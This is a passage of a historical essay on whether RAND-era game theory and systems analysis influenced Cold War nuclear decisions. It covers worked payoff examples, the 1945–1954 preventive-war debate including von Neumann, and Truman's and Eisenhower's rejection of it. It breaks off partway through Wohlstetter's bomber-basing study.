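# Did formal strategic theory make Cold War nuclear decisions safer or riskier?

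## What formal strategic theory was, and how its influence can be judged

Formal strategic theory uses explicit models to reason about war and threats. The analyst either states who the players are, what each can do and what each outcome is worth to them, or calculates how two forces would destroy one another. The theory developed in the United States after the Second World War, mostly among civilians and mostly in response to the atomic bomb. Military experience offered American planners little guidance on the weapon that had destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. The United States was the only country with the bomb until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own, years earlier than the American military had expected. From then on, any plan for nuclear war had to allow for an opponent who could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

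Opinions on how the theory affected nuclear decisions have always differed widely. The RAND Corporation, the research institute where much of the theory took shape, says on its website page *Our History* that its theories of deterrence "helped forestall the use of nuclear weapons". The British physicist P.M.S. Blackett, who had organised wartime operational research, thought in 1961 that the influence of game theory had been "almost wholly detrimental". *A Survey of Game Theory Models on Peace and War* (O'Neill, 1990) quotes his remark to dispute that game theory had much influence at all.

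### RAND and the hope for a science of war

General Henry "Hap" Arnold, who had commanded the Army Air Forces during the war, founded RAND because he wanted to keep the civilian scientists who had helped him fight it. Hounshell (1997), in *The Cold War, RAND, and the generation of knowledge, 1946-1962*, traces RAND's beginnings to a planning meeting in October 1945. By March 1946 a contract had made Project RAND a division of the Douglas Aircraft Company. It became an independent non-profit corporation in May 1948, after Douglas's managers began to worry that housing the Air Force's advisers would hurt their chances of selling aircraft to the Air Force. The Air Force went on paying most of RAND's bills until 1962.

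In 1962 Congress wanted the Air Force to spend less on consultants, and the Secretary of the Air Force tried to rein in RAND, which the service sponsored. RAND's president, Franklin Collbohm, answered that the only alternative to giving RAND what it wanted was to shut it down at once, and the Air Force gave way. The service plainly valued RAND's work, but this doesn't show that its generals did what the analysts recommended. The analysts also drew their salaries from the service whose bombers they were studying.

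Ambitions were high at first. John Williams, who ran RAND's Mathematics Department, wrote in 1947 that scientific methods had succeeded with small, isolated problems during the war, and that this suggested "the possibility of similarly treating the entire subject".

### Game theory, and why RAND cooled on it

Game theory seemed like the natural tool. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern had presented it in a 1944 book as the mathematics of choices whose outcomes depend on what others choose. Its most complete results are for two-player zero-sum games, in which one side loses whatever the other wins.

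Kahn and Mann (1957), in *Game Theory*, a draft chapter for a RAND book on military planning, explain the idea with a version of matching pennies. You and an opponent each secretly choose heads or tails. If both choose heads, he pays you two dollars. If both choose tails, nobody pays. If the choices differ, you pay him one dollar. Your winnings are then:

| | He plays heads | He plays tails |
| --- | --- | --- |
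| You play heads | +2 | −1 |
| You play tails | −1 | 0 |

Choosing each side half the time is a mistake. You would gain an average of 50 cents a round against heads but lose 50 cents against tails, so an opponent who notices will play tails every time. If you play heads with probability *p*, your average result in dollars is 2*p* − (1 − *p*), or 3*p* − 1, against heads and −*p* against tails. The two are equal when *p* is one quarter, and you then lose an average of 25 cents a round whatever he does. Any other mixture lets him win more. He can hold you to exactly that loss by also playing heads a quarter of the time. This is minimax play, in which each player minimizes the largest average loss the other can inflict. Von Neumann had proved in 1928 that in every game of this kind with finitely many options, the largest average gain one player can guarantee equals the smallest average loss the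 other can guarantee.

Dalkey (1964), a RAND analyst, said in the talk *Games and Simulations* that soldiers could see the attraction of a minimax plan. Such a plan is safe in that an enemy who plays badly cannot make it turn out worse, and a commander could even announce it in advance, so long as he kept each particular move secret. It also assumes that the other side will not cooperate, which suited people thinking about war.

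Dalkey adds that the enthusiasm "died down rather quickly". Games with any interesting military content turned out to be too hard to solve, even with the most powerful computers. There was also a conceptual problem, because nuclear war is not zero-sum and both sides can lose disastrously. Military game theory at RAND shrank to a small amount of work on minor tactical problems, such as when each side in a duel should fire its missile.

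Charles Hitch, an economist at RAND, made this point about nuclear war more forcefully in *Uncertainties in Operations Research* (1960). He objected that minimax reasoning left out deterrence, although Americans and Russians both presumably preferred no war to any other outcome. It also led to bad advice about secrecy. A player in a zero-sum game hides his moves, but a country that wants to deter an attack has to let its enemy know that it can retaliate. If the enemy wrongly fears an attack, the country also has to find some way to convince him that none is coming.

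Games in which both players can lose need a different idea of a solution. The mathematician John Nash supplied one in 1950. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own. Dalkey's talk includes a small example. Two sides, Blue and Red, are already at war, and each must aim at the other's weapons (counterforce) or at its cities. Neither can destroy enough weapons to save its own cities. Blue's result comes first in each box:

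| | Red aims at weapons | Red aims at cities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blue aims at weapons | even, even | disaster, win |
| Blue aims at cities | win, disaster | disaster, disaster |

Blue does better by hitting cities if Red aims at weapons, and loses nothing by hitting them if Red aims at cities, since Blue is ruined anyway. Red reasons the same way, so both sides lose their cities, although both would have preferred a draw. The Prisoner's Dilemma, which RAND mathematicians devised in 1950, poses a similar problem. Dalkey reports that analysts had used this sort of table to argue that nuclear war was irrational and therefore unlikely.

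He then changed one assumption, supposing that as each side neared the level of damage it could not recover from, it would give up more and more damage to the enemy to avoid further damage to itself. Now the game had an equilibrium in which each side sent 37.5% of its force against the enemy's weapons and neither suffered critical damage. Dalkey warned against taking this too seriously, since real national aims are surely more complicated. The two results matter for judging the theory's influence because whether limited nuclear war looked hopeless or manageable depended on the preferences the analyst assumed.

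### Calculating with forces

The core of RAND's work was systems analysis, a method of comparing whole military systems by cost and effect against an opponent who adapts. It grew out of wartime operations research, which had dealt with questions such as which formation bombers should fly over Germany. Those questions had few variables and an obvious aim, which was to lose as few aircraft as possible for a given amount of destruction. Systems analysts compared entire forces, many of them not yet built. Hounshell reports that the first large study, led by Edwin Paxson, covered more than 400,000 combinations of bombers and bombs, and that Paxson's team finished it in the tense days after news of the Soviet test arrived.

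RAND's researchers often found it harder to decide what a calculation should maximise than to do the computation. They called this the specification problem. Hitch gives the example of maximising the expected number of targets destroyed. By that measure, a force that would destroy the enemy twice over half the time, and fail completely the other half, scores the same as a force that is certain to destroy him once, yet nobody would be indifferent between them. Hitch also warned against building a study on best guesses. With ten uncertain factors, and a 60% chance of being right about each, the chance that all ten guesses are right is about 0.6%.

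Both problems matter when an official says that "the analysis" supports a decision. Somebody chose the measure and somebody made the guesses.

### Deterrence and bargaining

Deterrence means preventing an act by threatening harm that would outweigh the gain. The idea needs no mathematics. Bernard Brodie, a political scientist then at Yale, argued in 1946 that the chief purpose of armed forces must from then on be to avert wars. The analysts added persistent attention to whether the means of carrying out the threat would survive an attack.

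Kahn and Mann describe two neighbours who have each wired the other's house with explosives. Each has a very strong incentive to go first, and little except conscience and doubts about whether the wiring works to hold him back. Kahn and Mann guess that this game "does not have a future". In the strategists' terms, each neighbour has a first strike, an attack that opens the war, but neither has a second strike, retaliation by forces that survive such an attack. If both could count on retaliating, neither would need to rush to attack first.

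Thomas Schelling, an economist who spent a year at RAND in the late 1950s, treated the same situations as bargaining. His 1960 book, *The Strategy of Conflict*, is about threats, promises and limited war between opponents who share an interest in avoiding the worst outcomes. It contains some matrices, but most of the argument is in prose and relies on examples and analogies. *Social Scientists and Nuclear Deterrence*, a hostile essay in the magazine *Dissent*, criticizes his work for moving steadily from academic theory to practical policy. Schelling, whom the essay quotes, said that the two had "never been separate" in his thinking and that his interest in practical problems had prompted the theory.

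Later writers have tended to call all of this "game theory", which makes the theory's influence harder to judge. O'Neill, who builds game models himself, counts something as a game model only if it states its assumptions precisely and derives each side's best strategy. By that test, he finds almost nothing in the classic literature on nuclear strategy beyond Schelling's book and one paper on deterrence by the political scientist Morton Kaplan. Other supposed examples are war games, in which people play roles, systems analyses, or matrices in which the analyst simply assigned probabilities to the enemy's moves. Assigning such probabilities is ordinary decision theory, which von Neumann and Morgenstern had developed their methods to avoid. O'Neill also cites a survey of 177 strategists outside government that found only two mathematicians. He also cites Donald Brennan of the Hudson Institute,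 another centre of nuclear strategy, who estimated that the institute's reports might fill twenty feet of shelf, and that the pages discussing any concept from game theory could be counted on one hand.

O'Neill has a stake in this verdict, because he wants to rebut the view that game theory was tried and abandoned, and his test is strict. Still, Dalkey's account from inside RAND fits the verdict well. It describes a great deal of early effort, a few solved tactical games, and then very little. O'Neill's count does not rule out a subtler influence, which could reach even a president who had never seen a game matrix. Anatol Rapoport, a game theorist and peace activist, objected that the mere existence of a formal theory of conflict led people to expect that clever reasoning could solve nuclear dilemmas.

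It is therefore better to ask separately about the mathematics of games, the calculation of force exchanges and Schelling's bargaining theory. They had different authors and readers, and even if nobody in the White House used the mathematics, the force calculations could still have influenced decisions.

### Mathematicians and social scientists

RAND's own staff disagreed about how far formal models could go. Some of the friction was petty. According to *The Science of Strategy*, a book chapter on the deterrence theorists, John Williams came to think that Hans Speier, head of the Social Science Division, had hired too many people who were using RAND as a base for their doctoral research. Other disagreements were substantive, and in the mid-1950s the two camps built rival simulations of the Cold War, both called "Cold War Game". *Moral Choices Without Moral Language*, a 2021 article in the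 *Texas National Security Review*, compares the two games using RAND's archives.

In the mathematicians' version of the game, the players managed nineteen countries between them, each with a five-commodity economy. A table set the effects of a hydrogen bomb attack in advance, in one case the loss of half the target's capital and 30% of its population. Olaf Helmer, one of the designers, wanted only the designers to use judgement, when they set up the model, and thought of the player as "something like an analogue computer". In one round the United States and the Soviet Union opened with hydrogen bombs, and a third player, a synthetic Middle East, then occupied both countries.

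The social scientists thought the design ridiculous. In their own game, area specialists played governments and could attempt anything a real government might plausibly do. Referees passed on secret moves in full, in part or in garbled form, and a "Committee on Nature" introduced famines, inventions and the deaths of important people. The group played the game four times between February 1955 and April 1956, the last time with three senior State Department officers taking part, and no player used a nuclear weapon.

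*Moral Choices Without Moral Language* attributes the difference to realism, arguing that players who felt the weight of a decision grew cautious. That is plausible, and later games of the social scientists' type at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology are consistent with it, since players used nuclear weapons in only two of 26. But the comparison is weak as an experiment because the games had different players and rules, there were few rounds, and self-interest could explain much of the caution. Hitch had complained in 1960 that you never know why a game came out as it did. The episode does show that RAND had no single view of nuclear war for a president to absorb. It also gives some reason to suspect that how abstractly people picture a nuclear war affects how readily they start one, at least in a game.

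### How a theory could reach a decision

The most obvious route of influence is direct advice, in which an analyst briefs an official who then acts on the briefing. It is also the easiest to check, because it tends to leave a dated paper, which must predate the decision to have influenced it.

Influence through vocabulary is harder to trace. Kahn and Mann expected little from the numerical answers to particular games, but they hoped that game theory would train judgement, and they thought its technical terms valuable in themselves. An official who has learned to ask whether a force could survive a first strike may see a problem differently from one who has not, and may never know where the question came from. But people also pick up fashionable words without the reasoning behind them, so a strategist's phrase in a president's speech is weak evidence of the theory's influence.

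Theory can also shape how many missiles a country buys, where it puts them, and what its war plan aims them at. These choices outlast the people who made them and limit what a leader can order in a crisis years later. But some of what looks like influence is justification after the fact, when an official who has already made a decision cites a study to make it look scientific. Usually, the only way to tell this from advice is by the order of events, which is often unclear.

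A deeper problem with the evidence is that there has been no nuclear war since the bombing of 1945, so the theories have never been tested in one. Dalkey remarked that actual military engagements were "much too rare" to test even much more modest models. The absence of war could mean that theory helped, that it made no difference, or that it raised the danger and everyone was lucky. Leaders have seriously contemplated using nuclear weapons in very few crises, and each crisis had its own personalities and accidents. Governments kept the records secret for decades and have not released all of them.

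Testimony from the people involved is also hard to rely on. Advisers have reason to exaggerate their influence. RAND's *Project AIR FORCE* (1996), a volume celebrating fifty years of Air Force contracts, includes a staff member's claim that one RAND argument would "shake the foundations of nuclear deterrence policy". Advisers can also have reason to play their influence down, especially since the film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) made the RAND analyst a figure of horror. Albert Wohlstetter, one of RAND's most prominent strategists, said in 1991 that the early literature on RAND scientists using game theory to reach authoritative decisions had been "a vast exaggeration". O'Neill's count suggests he may well have been right, but he was not neutral. Even people who are trying to be honest are poor at explaining their own decisions.

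With evidence like this, a close look at particular decisions is more useful than a general verdict. For each decision, the questions are whether the theory reached the people who decided, whether it pushed them towards restraint or escalation, and whether they would probably have decided the same without it. The last is the hardest to answer, because the strategists' conclusions could often be reached without the theory. O'Neill points out that looking at a war from the enemy's side must be as old as warfare, and a general or a diplomat with no model might have given the same advice.

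There are three rival answers to whether formal strategic theory made nuclear decisions safer or riskier. The first is that it restrained leaders, who learned from it that forces able to survive an attack remove the reason to strike first, and that opponents share an interest in avoiding catastrophe. The second is that it made escalation seem acceptable, because it suggested that nuclear war could be calculated and threats skillfully adjusted. The third is that it mostly provided learned language for decisions that leaders made out of fear, politics and the interests of the armed services.

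## The call for preventive war against the Soviet Union, 1945–1954

The first nuclear decision that formal strategic theory could have influenced was whether to attack the Soviet Union while it had few or no nuclear weapons. This would have been a preventive war, which a country starts when no enemy attack is imminent because it expects a later war to be worse. In preemption, a country strikes first because it believes an enemy attack is imminent. Presidents Truman and Eisenhower both refused to start a preventive war, but neither gave up the option of preemption.

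The call for preventive war comes up in many arguments about game theory because John von Neumann, who did more than anyone else to create the subject, wanted to attack the Soviet Union. Some scholars think the mathematics led him to this view. If they are right, game theory's first contribution to nuclear policy was an argument for killing millions of people, which two presidents wisely ignored.

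### Who wanted war

General Leslie Groves, who had run the project that built the atomic bomb, wrote in a 1946 memorandum that if the United States were "ruthlessly realistic", it would let no country make nuclear weapons except a firm ally that Americans trusted completely. If any other country tried, the United States would destroy that country's capacity to make them before the country became a threat. The wording leaves some doubt about whether Groves was recommending this or only describing what ruthlessness would require. The economist Field (2014) quotes the memorandum, along with many blunter proposals, in *Schelling, von Neumann, and the Event that Didn't Occur*, which draws heavily on the archival research of the historian Marc Trachtenberg.

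Some of the proposals came from official bodies. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, appointed a board to evaluate the American atomic bomb tests of 1946 at Bikini in the Pacific. Karl Compton, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, chaired it. The board reported in December 1947 that "offensive measures will be the only generally effective means of defense" and that Americans should revise their traditional idea of what counts as aggression. According to Gentile (2000), in *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*, the Chiefs agreed that the president should consider such a change. They sent him the report with the relevant paragraphs in brackets and noted that the decision was political and therefore his.

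In August 1950 Francis Matthews, the Secretary of the Navy, told an audience at the Boston Navy Yard that the United States should be willing to pay "even the price of instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". The administration disowned the speech. General Orvil Anderson, who commanded the Air War College, taught that an enemy commits an act of war by building a force intended to destroy you, so destroying that force first is self-defence. Shortly after Matthews's speech, Anderson recommended preventive war in an interview, and the Air Force chief of staff, General Hoyt Vandenberg, removed him from his post.

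Others wanted an ultimatum. William Laurence, the science correspondent of the *New York Times*, proposed in 1948 giving the Soviets a choice between closing their atomic plants and all-out nuclear war. Winston Churchill favoured threatening to destroy those plants unless the Soviets left East Germany. An ultimatum differs from a decision for war because it gives the other side a way out, but it comes close to one if the side issuing it expects a refusal.

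This is the source of a long dispute about the philosopher Bertrand Russell, whom Field counts among the advocates. *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, an article in the journal of Russell studies, defends him by arguing that he never called for immediate and unconditional war. Russell wanted a world authority to control atomic weapons, and he wanted the West to threaten the Soviet Union with war if it would not join. He preferred a negotiated agreement, and he changed his strategy in the 1950s, once both powers had exploded hydrogen bombs and the arms race was fully under way. The distinction between conditional and unconditional war is real, and Russell's later, muddled denials have made him look more evasive than he probably was. But he was prepared for the threat to fail. He wrote in October 1945 that if the Soviet Union still refused after time for reflection,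 war would be justified and a pretext "would not be difficult to find".

Field also lists the physicist Leo Szilard, without qualification. His place on such lists is contested, and there is a good case for leaving him off, because he had petitioned against using the bomb on Japanese cities and spent much of the late 1940s campaigning for an understanding with Moscow.

The proposals continued after the Soviet test of 1949, and under Eisenhower some came from within the government. In the spring of 1953 a study committee under James Doolittle, a retired Air Force general, recommended giving the Soviet Union two years to come to terms or else risk global nuclear war. An Air Force study made a similar argument that August. In May 1954 the Advanced Study Group, which worked for the Joint Chiefs, wanted the United States to consider "deliberately precipitating war with the Soviet Union in the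 near future".

It is uncertain how many people thought this way. Bernard Brodie, the early theorist of deterrence, wrote in 1959 that before 1950 preventive war had been a "live issue" among "a very small but earnest minority" of Americans. But Trachtenberg's article *A "Wasting Asset"?* (1988–89) found that thinking about preventive war was surprisingly widespread in the government up to 1954. The title refers to the American lead in nuclear weapons, which officials expected to lose its value as the Soviet arsenal grew. The two accounts are compatible, because a small minority of Americans could include many generals. It may also matter that many of the advocates belonged to the Air Force, which would have carried out the attack.

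### Von Neumann and the Prisoner's Dilemma

The best-known evidence for von Neumann's view is a single remark: "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" Writers usually trace it to Clay Blair's obituary in *Life* magazine of 25 February 1957, published seventeen days after von Neumann died. Books often date the remark to 1950, when he reportedly made it, but the obituary appeared seven years later.

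A journalist's report of a dead man's conversation is decent evidence of his general attitude, but poor evidence of his exact words and worse evidence of his reasons. The remark contains no payoffs, does not mention game theory, and does not show that he gave this advice to anyone who could have acted on it.

The link to game theory depends on the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the usual nuclear version, each government either waits or attacks without knowing what the other has chosen. Each side ranks the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with the American ranking listed first.

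| | Soviet Union waits | Soviet Union attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States waits | 3, 3 (status quo) | 1, 4 (Soviet victory) |
| United States attacks | 4, 1 (American victory) | 2, 2 (nuclear war) |

If the Soviet Union waits, the United States gets 3 by waiting and 4 by attacking. If the Soviet Union attacks, the United States gets 1 by waiting and 2 by attacking. Attacking is better in both cases, so it "strictly dominates" waiting, and the United States does not need to guess what the Soviets will do. The Soviet Union is in the same position, so both attack and each get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had waited. Mutual attack is the only Nash equilibrium, because in any other outcome at least one side would gain by changing its own choice.

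The result depends entirely on each side's preferring victory to the status quo. Suppose instead that both governments would rather keep the peace than win a nuclear war, and leave everything else as it was:

| | Soviet Union waits | Soviet Union attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States waits | 4, 4 (status quo) | 1, 3 (Soviet victory) |
| United States attacks | 3, 1 (American victory) | 2, 2 (nuclear war) |

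If the Soviet Union waits, the United States now gets 4 by waiting and only 3 by attacking. Neither side gains by attacking while the other waits, so mutual waiting is an equilibrium. Mutual attack is still an equilibrium, because a country that expects an attack does better by attacking than by waiting.

In this second game, a government's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Suppose the numbers are measured values and *q* is the probability that the Soviet Union waits. Waiting is then worth 4*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + 3*q*, to the United States, and attacking is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 + *q*, so waiting is better if *q* is more than one half. Other numbers in the same order would also produce a threshold, though perhaps a different one. This is why fear of an imminent attack, which Schelling later analysed, can be dangerous even between governments that both want peace.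 If the United States has the peaceful preferences but thinks the Soviet Union has the preferences in the first table, it should expect an attack and strike too. A model can therefore support either war or peace, depending on what the analyst believes about Soviet intentions, and that belief has to come from outside the mathematics.

### The dispute between Field and Zagare

Field thinks the first table was the right one. He argues that the two countries were in a Prisoner's Dilemma that they could play only once, as long as each had some chance of destroying the other's forces or its will to retaliate. The stronger side should strike to finish off its opponent, and the weaker side should strike to use its weapons before losing them and to reduce the coming blow. Rational, purely self-interested players therefore had to attack, and Field says von Neumann understood this better than anyone.

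But neither country attacked. Field compares this with laboratory experiments in which many people cooperate in one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas, although game theory predicts that none will. He infers that deterrence worked because people are not the selfish calculators the theory assumes, and that the theory offers little guidance about war.

The political scientist Zagare (2018), in *Explaining the Long Peace*, disagrees with nearly all of this, starting with the history. Field calls it indisputable that von Neumann saw the nuclear confrontation as a Prisoner's Dilemma. But William Poundstone, whose book Field relies on, thought it unlikely that von Neumann or anyone else explicitly did so around 1950, and found it more plausible that von Neumann had a zero-sum game in mind. The Prisoner's Dilemma is not zero-sum, since both players can do worse than they would have done in peace.

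Zagare's other main objection is that the Prisoner's Dilemma gives no advantage to the player who moves first. In the ordinary version, the players choose simultaneously or in secret, so neither can gain by going first. The outcome is the same if the United States moves first and the Soviet Union sees the move before replying. If the United States waits, the Soviet Union does best to attack, getting 4 instead of 3. If the United States attacks, the Soviet Union does best to attack back, getting 2 instead of 1. The United States can foresee both replies, so it attacks, and each side gets 2. But someone who wants to bomb today instead of tomorrow must think that going first brings some gain. So either von Neumann had a different game in mind or, as Zagare puts it, he was not a very good game theorist.

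Zagare is right about the evidence, which matters more for judging the theory's influence. His point about timing is narrower, because attack dominates in the Prisoner's Dilemma whoever moves first, so a government that really had those preferences would attack. The weak part of Field's argument is the claim that selfishness produces those preferences. A thoroughly selfish leader can prefer peace to a victory in which he loses several of his own cities. Zagare similarly observes that Eisenhower could have been as rational and self-regarding as the men urging him to attack and still have seen the situation differently. The fact that neither country attacked is at least as good evidence that they weren't in a Prisoner's Dilemma as it is that game theory fails or that the leaders were unselfish.

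The dates also suggest that the Prisoner's Dilemma did not inspire the campaign. The game first appeared in 1950, after Groves, the Bikini board and Laurence had all made their proposals. Apart from von Neumann, the clearest personal link with game theory is John Williams, the head of RAND's Mathematics Department. Field describes him as a forceful advocate of attacking the Soviet Union to wipe out its atomic capability. Williams could have reached this view without game theory, as generals with no interest in the subject had done before him.

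### The closing window

The advocates' argument was about time, which the Prisoner's Dilemma leaves out. The game also tempts both sides to attack at once. The Office of Net Assessment's *Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a study for the Pentagon, observes that preventive war normally tempts only the country that expects its position to get worse. The other country would rather wait.

The argument for preventive war is that a country should attack now if the harm from war now is less than the harm from a later war multiplied by the probability of that later war. If war now would do 10 units of harm, and war after the Soviets have built up their arsenal would do 100, attacking does less expected harm than waiting when the probability of a later war is above 10%. The argument therefore favors attacking for somebody who puts that probability at 20%, but waiting for somebody who puts it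 at 5%.

The case for preventive war depended on the probability of a later war, which nobody knew. The proposals that Field and Gentile quote give no figure for it, and most of them treat a later war as close to certain. If the risk were 1% a year, the chance of war would be about 9.6% over ten years, just under the break-even point, and about 18% over twenty years, well over it. The same estimate of the annual risk can therefore support either peace or preventive war, depending on how far ahead you look.

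The formula also favors attacking because it assumes that war now would remove the danger for good. If an attack left a 5% chance of another war on the later scale, its total expected cost would be 15, and the break-even probability would rise to 15%. If the first war also turned out to be long, with a cost of 40, the probability would have to be above 45%. The formula also ignores that a government can reconsider next year if it waits, but not if it attacks. The result also depends on whose deaths are counted, since Soviet deaths would be nearly certain in a war now.

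Writing the argument down in this way might have helped the officials who had to judge it, but there is little sign that anyone did so for them. They received the older, verbal argument that the United States had to act before its advantage disappeared. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1954) used a version of it in a memorandum to the Secretary of Defense on 23 June. They expected the Soviets to neutralize American atomic superiority late in the period from fiscal year 1956 to 1959, and they wanted the United States and its allies to decide what to demand and press for it while the superiority lasted. According to the official history, *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy, 1953-1954* (Watson, 1998), this was one of several such warnings that year. In May the Chiefs had warned that once both sides had plenty of atomic weapons, the Soviets might pursue world domination through a series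 of local aggressions that the allies could not afford to oppose one by one.

The paper from the Chiefs' Advanced Study Group proposed preventive war, but the Chiefs' own memorandum did not. The Chiefs wanted to confront the Soviet leaders with serious risks to their regime and regarded further negotiation as useless until the Soviets changed their ways. It isn't obvious how the United States could have pressed them to change without being ready to fight.

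The call for preventive war required no new theory. The Net Assessment study cites a Latin maxim that for centuries advised statesmen to prevent rather than be prevented, and it mentions Polish and French thoughts of a preventive war against Hitler. Pearl Harbor had given Americans a recent lesson in surprise attack. The Air Force also had its own doctrine, which Gentile traces to interwar proponents of strategic bombing such as the Italian Giulio Douhet, who looked to air campaigns against an enemy's means of making war. If bombers always get through, the only defence is to destroy them on the ground. This reasoning is a theory, but it has no explicit payoffs, and its adherents reached their conclusion without consulting RAND. Fear of a closing window of opportunity, heightened by the bomb and by air doctrine, explains the advocates' behaviour far better than game theory does.

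### How Truman and Eisenhower refused

Truman wrote in his memoirs that war prevents nothing "except peace". His government gave fuller reasons against preventive war in *NSC 68*, a National Security Council review of policy towards the Soviet Union completed in April 1950. The review is alarmed in tone and famous for its call for a large military build-up. It considers four courses of action, including war.

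Some advocates of war believed that the free world would mobilize its resources only in the crisis of a war, and the drafters called this a powerful argument in the light of history. Their first objection was military. They expected an atomic attack to be a heavy blow but not to make the Kremlin surrender, and the Soviet army could still overrun most or all of Europe and Asia. The probable result was a long war that would destroy the free institutions of Western Europe.

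NSC 68 also raised moral objections. A surprise attack would be "repugnant to many Americans", who would doubt that their government had tried everything else. Such doubts would be even more common in Western Europe. It would therefore be hard to build a satisfactory international order after the war, and victory would bring the United States little closer to winning the ideological conflict. NSC 68 admitted that these considerations were imponderable, but held that they were no less weighty. It ruled out any attack that was not "demonstrably in the nature of a counter-attack" to a blow already on its way or about to come.

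The military objection to preventive war had some calculation behind it. In 1949 a committee working for the Joint Chiefs estimated the effects of dropping American atomic bombs on seventy Soviet cities. According to Gentile, it found that the attack would destroy 30 to 40% of Soviet industry without much affecting the public's will, and might even unite the people and make them keener to fight. The committee still thought atomic bombing was the only way to do serious damage quickly if war came. Its study was the closest thing to formal analysis in the whole debate, and it made preventive war look worse. But it was an estimate of bomb damage, not a RAND study, and it used no game theory.

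Eisenhower had more weapons than Truman and was at first less certain about rejecting preventive war. In September 1953 he wrote to his Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, that maintaining a sufficient deterrent indefinitely might drive the country to war or to some form of dictatorship. In that case, Americans might have to consider whether their duty to future generations required them to "initiate war at the most propitious moment that we could designate". This was the closing-window argument, made by the one man who could have acted on it, though he was partly worried about what a permanent arms race would do to the American economy and American freedom. His uncertainty suggests that the United States was not bound to refuse preventive war.

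By the following year he had settled the question, and in August 1954 he publicly rejected preventive war. He told a questioner that it would be wrong to ignore the influence of the hydrogen bomb on American thinking, according to a report in New Zealand's The Press, *U.S. Rejects Proposal For Preventive War* (1954). At the National Security Council (1954) meeting of 21 December, Dulles remarked that "of course" the government had ruled it out. He spent more time on two milder ideas, breaking up the Soviet bloc by force while America still had the advantage and giving the Soviets an ultimatum against taking any more countries. He thought the first would lead to general war. Even if it worked, he thought, the Soviet Union would still have its nuclear weapons, and the free world would probably fall apart too because America's allies would never go along with it. He expected an ultimatum to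 be disastrous for allied unity as well. George Humphrey, the Treasury Secretary, said that preventive war was "obviously out" and that rolling back communism by force was not worth the risks or the loss of allies.

NSC 5501, the policy paper that came out of these discussions, began as a draft in December. The State Department's representative had pressed for it to explicitly renounce preventive war and provocative acts. The final text, which Eisenhower approved on 7 January 1955, committed America and the allied governments to rejecting both preventive war and any act "intended to provoke war". It left the American government free to risk general war in response to Soviet aggression.

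The Net Assessment study names Americans' moral aversion to starting wars as probably the most important reason for their restraint. It is hard to be sure, because NSC 68 put doubts about winning first and the discussion in December 1954 was mostly about allies and risk. Yet the ministers in that discussion mentioned preventive war only as something already excluded, and it seems likely that moral aversion had helped to exclude it. General Matthew Ridgway, the Army's chief of staff in 1954, later made the moral argument in American Heritage, calling the use of nuclear weapons in a preventive war a step towards international immorality. We can't tell whether morality would have been enough to prevent war if the military had promised a quick victory and the allies had agreed.

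Field thinks the archives show "how close the country came" to attacking. They do show that serious people repeatedly argued for an attack, but also that Truman and Eisenhower turned it down each time. Both presidents would almost certainly have done the same without game theory. Their reasons concerned allies, conscience, and what would be left to govern after a victory. Neither their reasons nor the advocates' case included game theory.

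Three members of the Gaither Committee raised preventive war again in the autumn of 1957, around the time the Soviets launched the first satellite, despite the earlier decision against it. Eisenhower had asked the committee to study US defences against nuclear attack. He did not take up the idea. A later National Security Council report called preventive war unacceptable to both the United States and its major allies, and concluded that the country had to reduce the Soviet threat by other means, such as an arms control agreement with safeguards.

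Preemption remained an option. NSC 68 had already advised the United States to be ready to strike "if possible, before the Soviet blow is actually delivered". Field notes that Eisenhower was willing to use nuclear weapons first if a Soviet conventional attack on Western Europe was imminent, and that American war plans provided for this. The bombers for those plans were kept at a limited number of air bases, many within reach of a Soviet attack.

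## RAND's bomber-basing study and the secure second strike, 1951–1959

In the summer of 1951 the Air Staff, the Air Force's headquarters staff, asked RAND about its bombers and their bases. A small team under Albert Wohlstetter, a mathematical logician by training, took on the job. At first it looked like a logistics problem. The B-47, which would make up most of the bomber force by 1956, could attack targets up to about 1,750 nautical miles from its base without refuelling, but the nearest bases in the United States were about 3,300 nautical miles from Soviet industry. The Strategic Air Command (SAC), which flew the long-range bombers, planned to close the gap by sending nearly all its B-47s overseas as soon as a war began.

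In 1952 General Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, asked the team to work faster. RAND briefed the Air Staff and several commands on the results, so the work reached the people who made the decisions. *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, April 1954) set out the full analysis.

### Letting the Soviets move first

The team compared four ways of using the bombers planned for 1956 to 1961. All four relied on American bases in peacetime and differed in what would happen once war began.

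| In wartime the bombers would | Advantage | Drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operate from overseas bases near the Soviet Union | Short flights to the targets | Soviet aircraft could easily reach the bases |
| Operate from overseas bases further back | Fewer Soviet aircraft could reach them | Longer flights, and a few atomic bombs could still destroy the force |
| Operate from the United States and refuel in the air | Distance from the enemy, and radar warning | A huge fleet of tankers |
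| Operate from the United States and land overseas for a few hours to refuel | Distance, warning and cheap fuel | The refuelling bases needed some defence |

Tankers made long-range bombing expensive. A B-47 force that relied on them to reach targets 3,600 nautical miles away cost three times as much as one attacking at 1,750 miles without refuelling, and a force attacking at 5,200 miles cost ten times as much. A refuelling base on the ground added only about 15% to the three-year cost of a bomber wing. Wohlstetter and colleagues estimated that a summer campaign to destroy 80% of a chosen set of Soviet industrial targets would cost 3.2 times as much with air refuelling as with ground refuelling.

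Judged only by distance to the target, the best bases were those closest to the Soviet Union. The team then assumed that the Soviets would attack those bases. Five-sixths of the overseas bases were within 100 miles of the sea, where radar could give little warning. A single 40-kiloton bomb, more than twice as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, would probably wreck or badly damage at least 80% of the aircraft on a base. Flying from forward bases still cost less than relying on tankers if the Soviets used thirty 100-kiloton bombs against SAC, but not if they used 120. Bases further back did worst of all, because SAC would pay for the extra distance and still lose its bombers on the ground.

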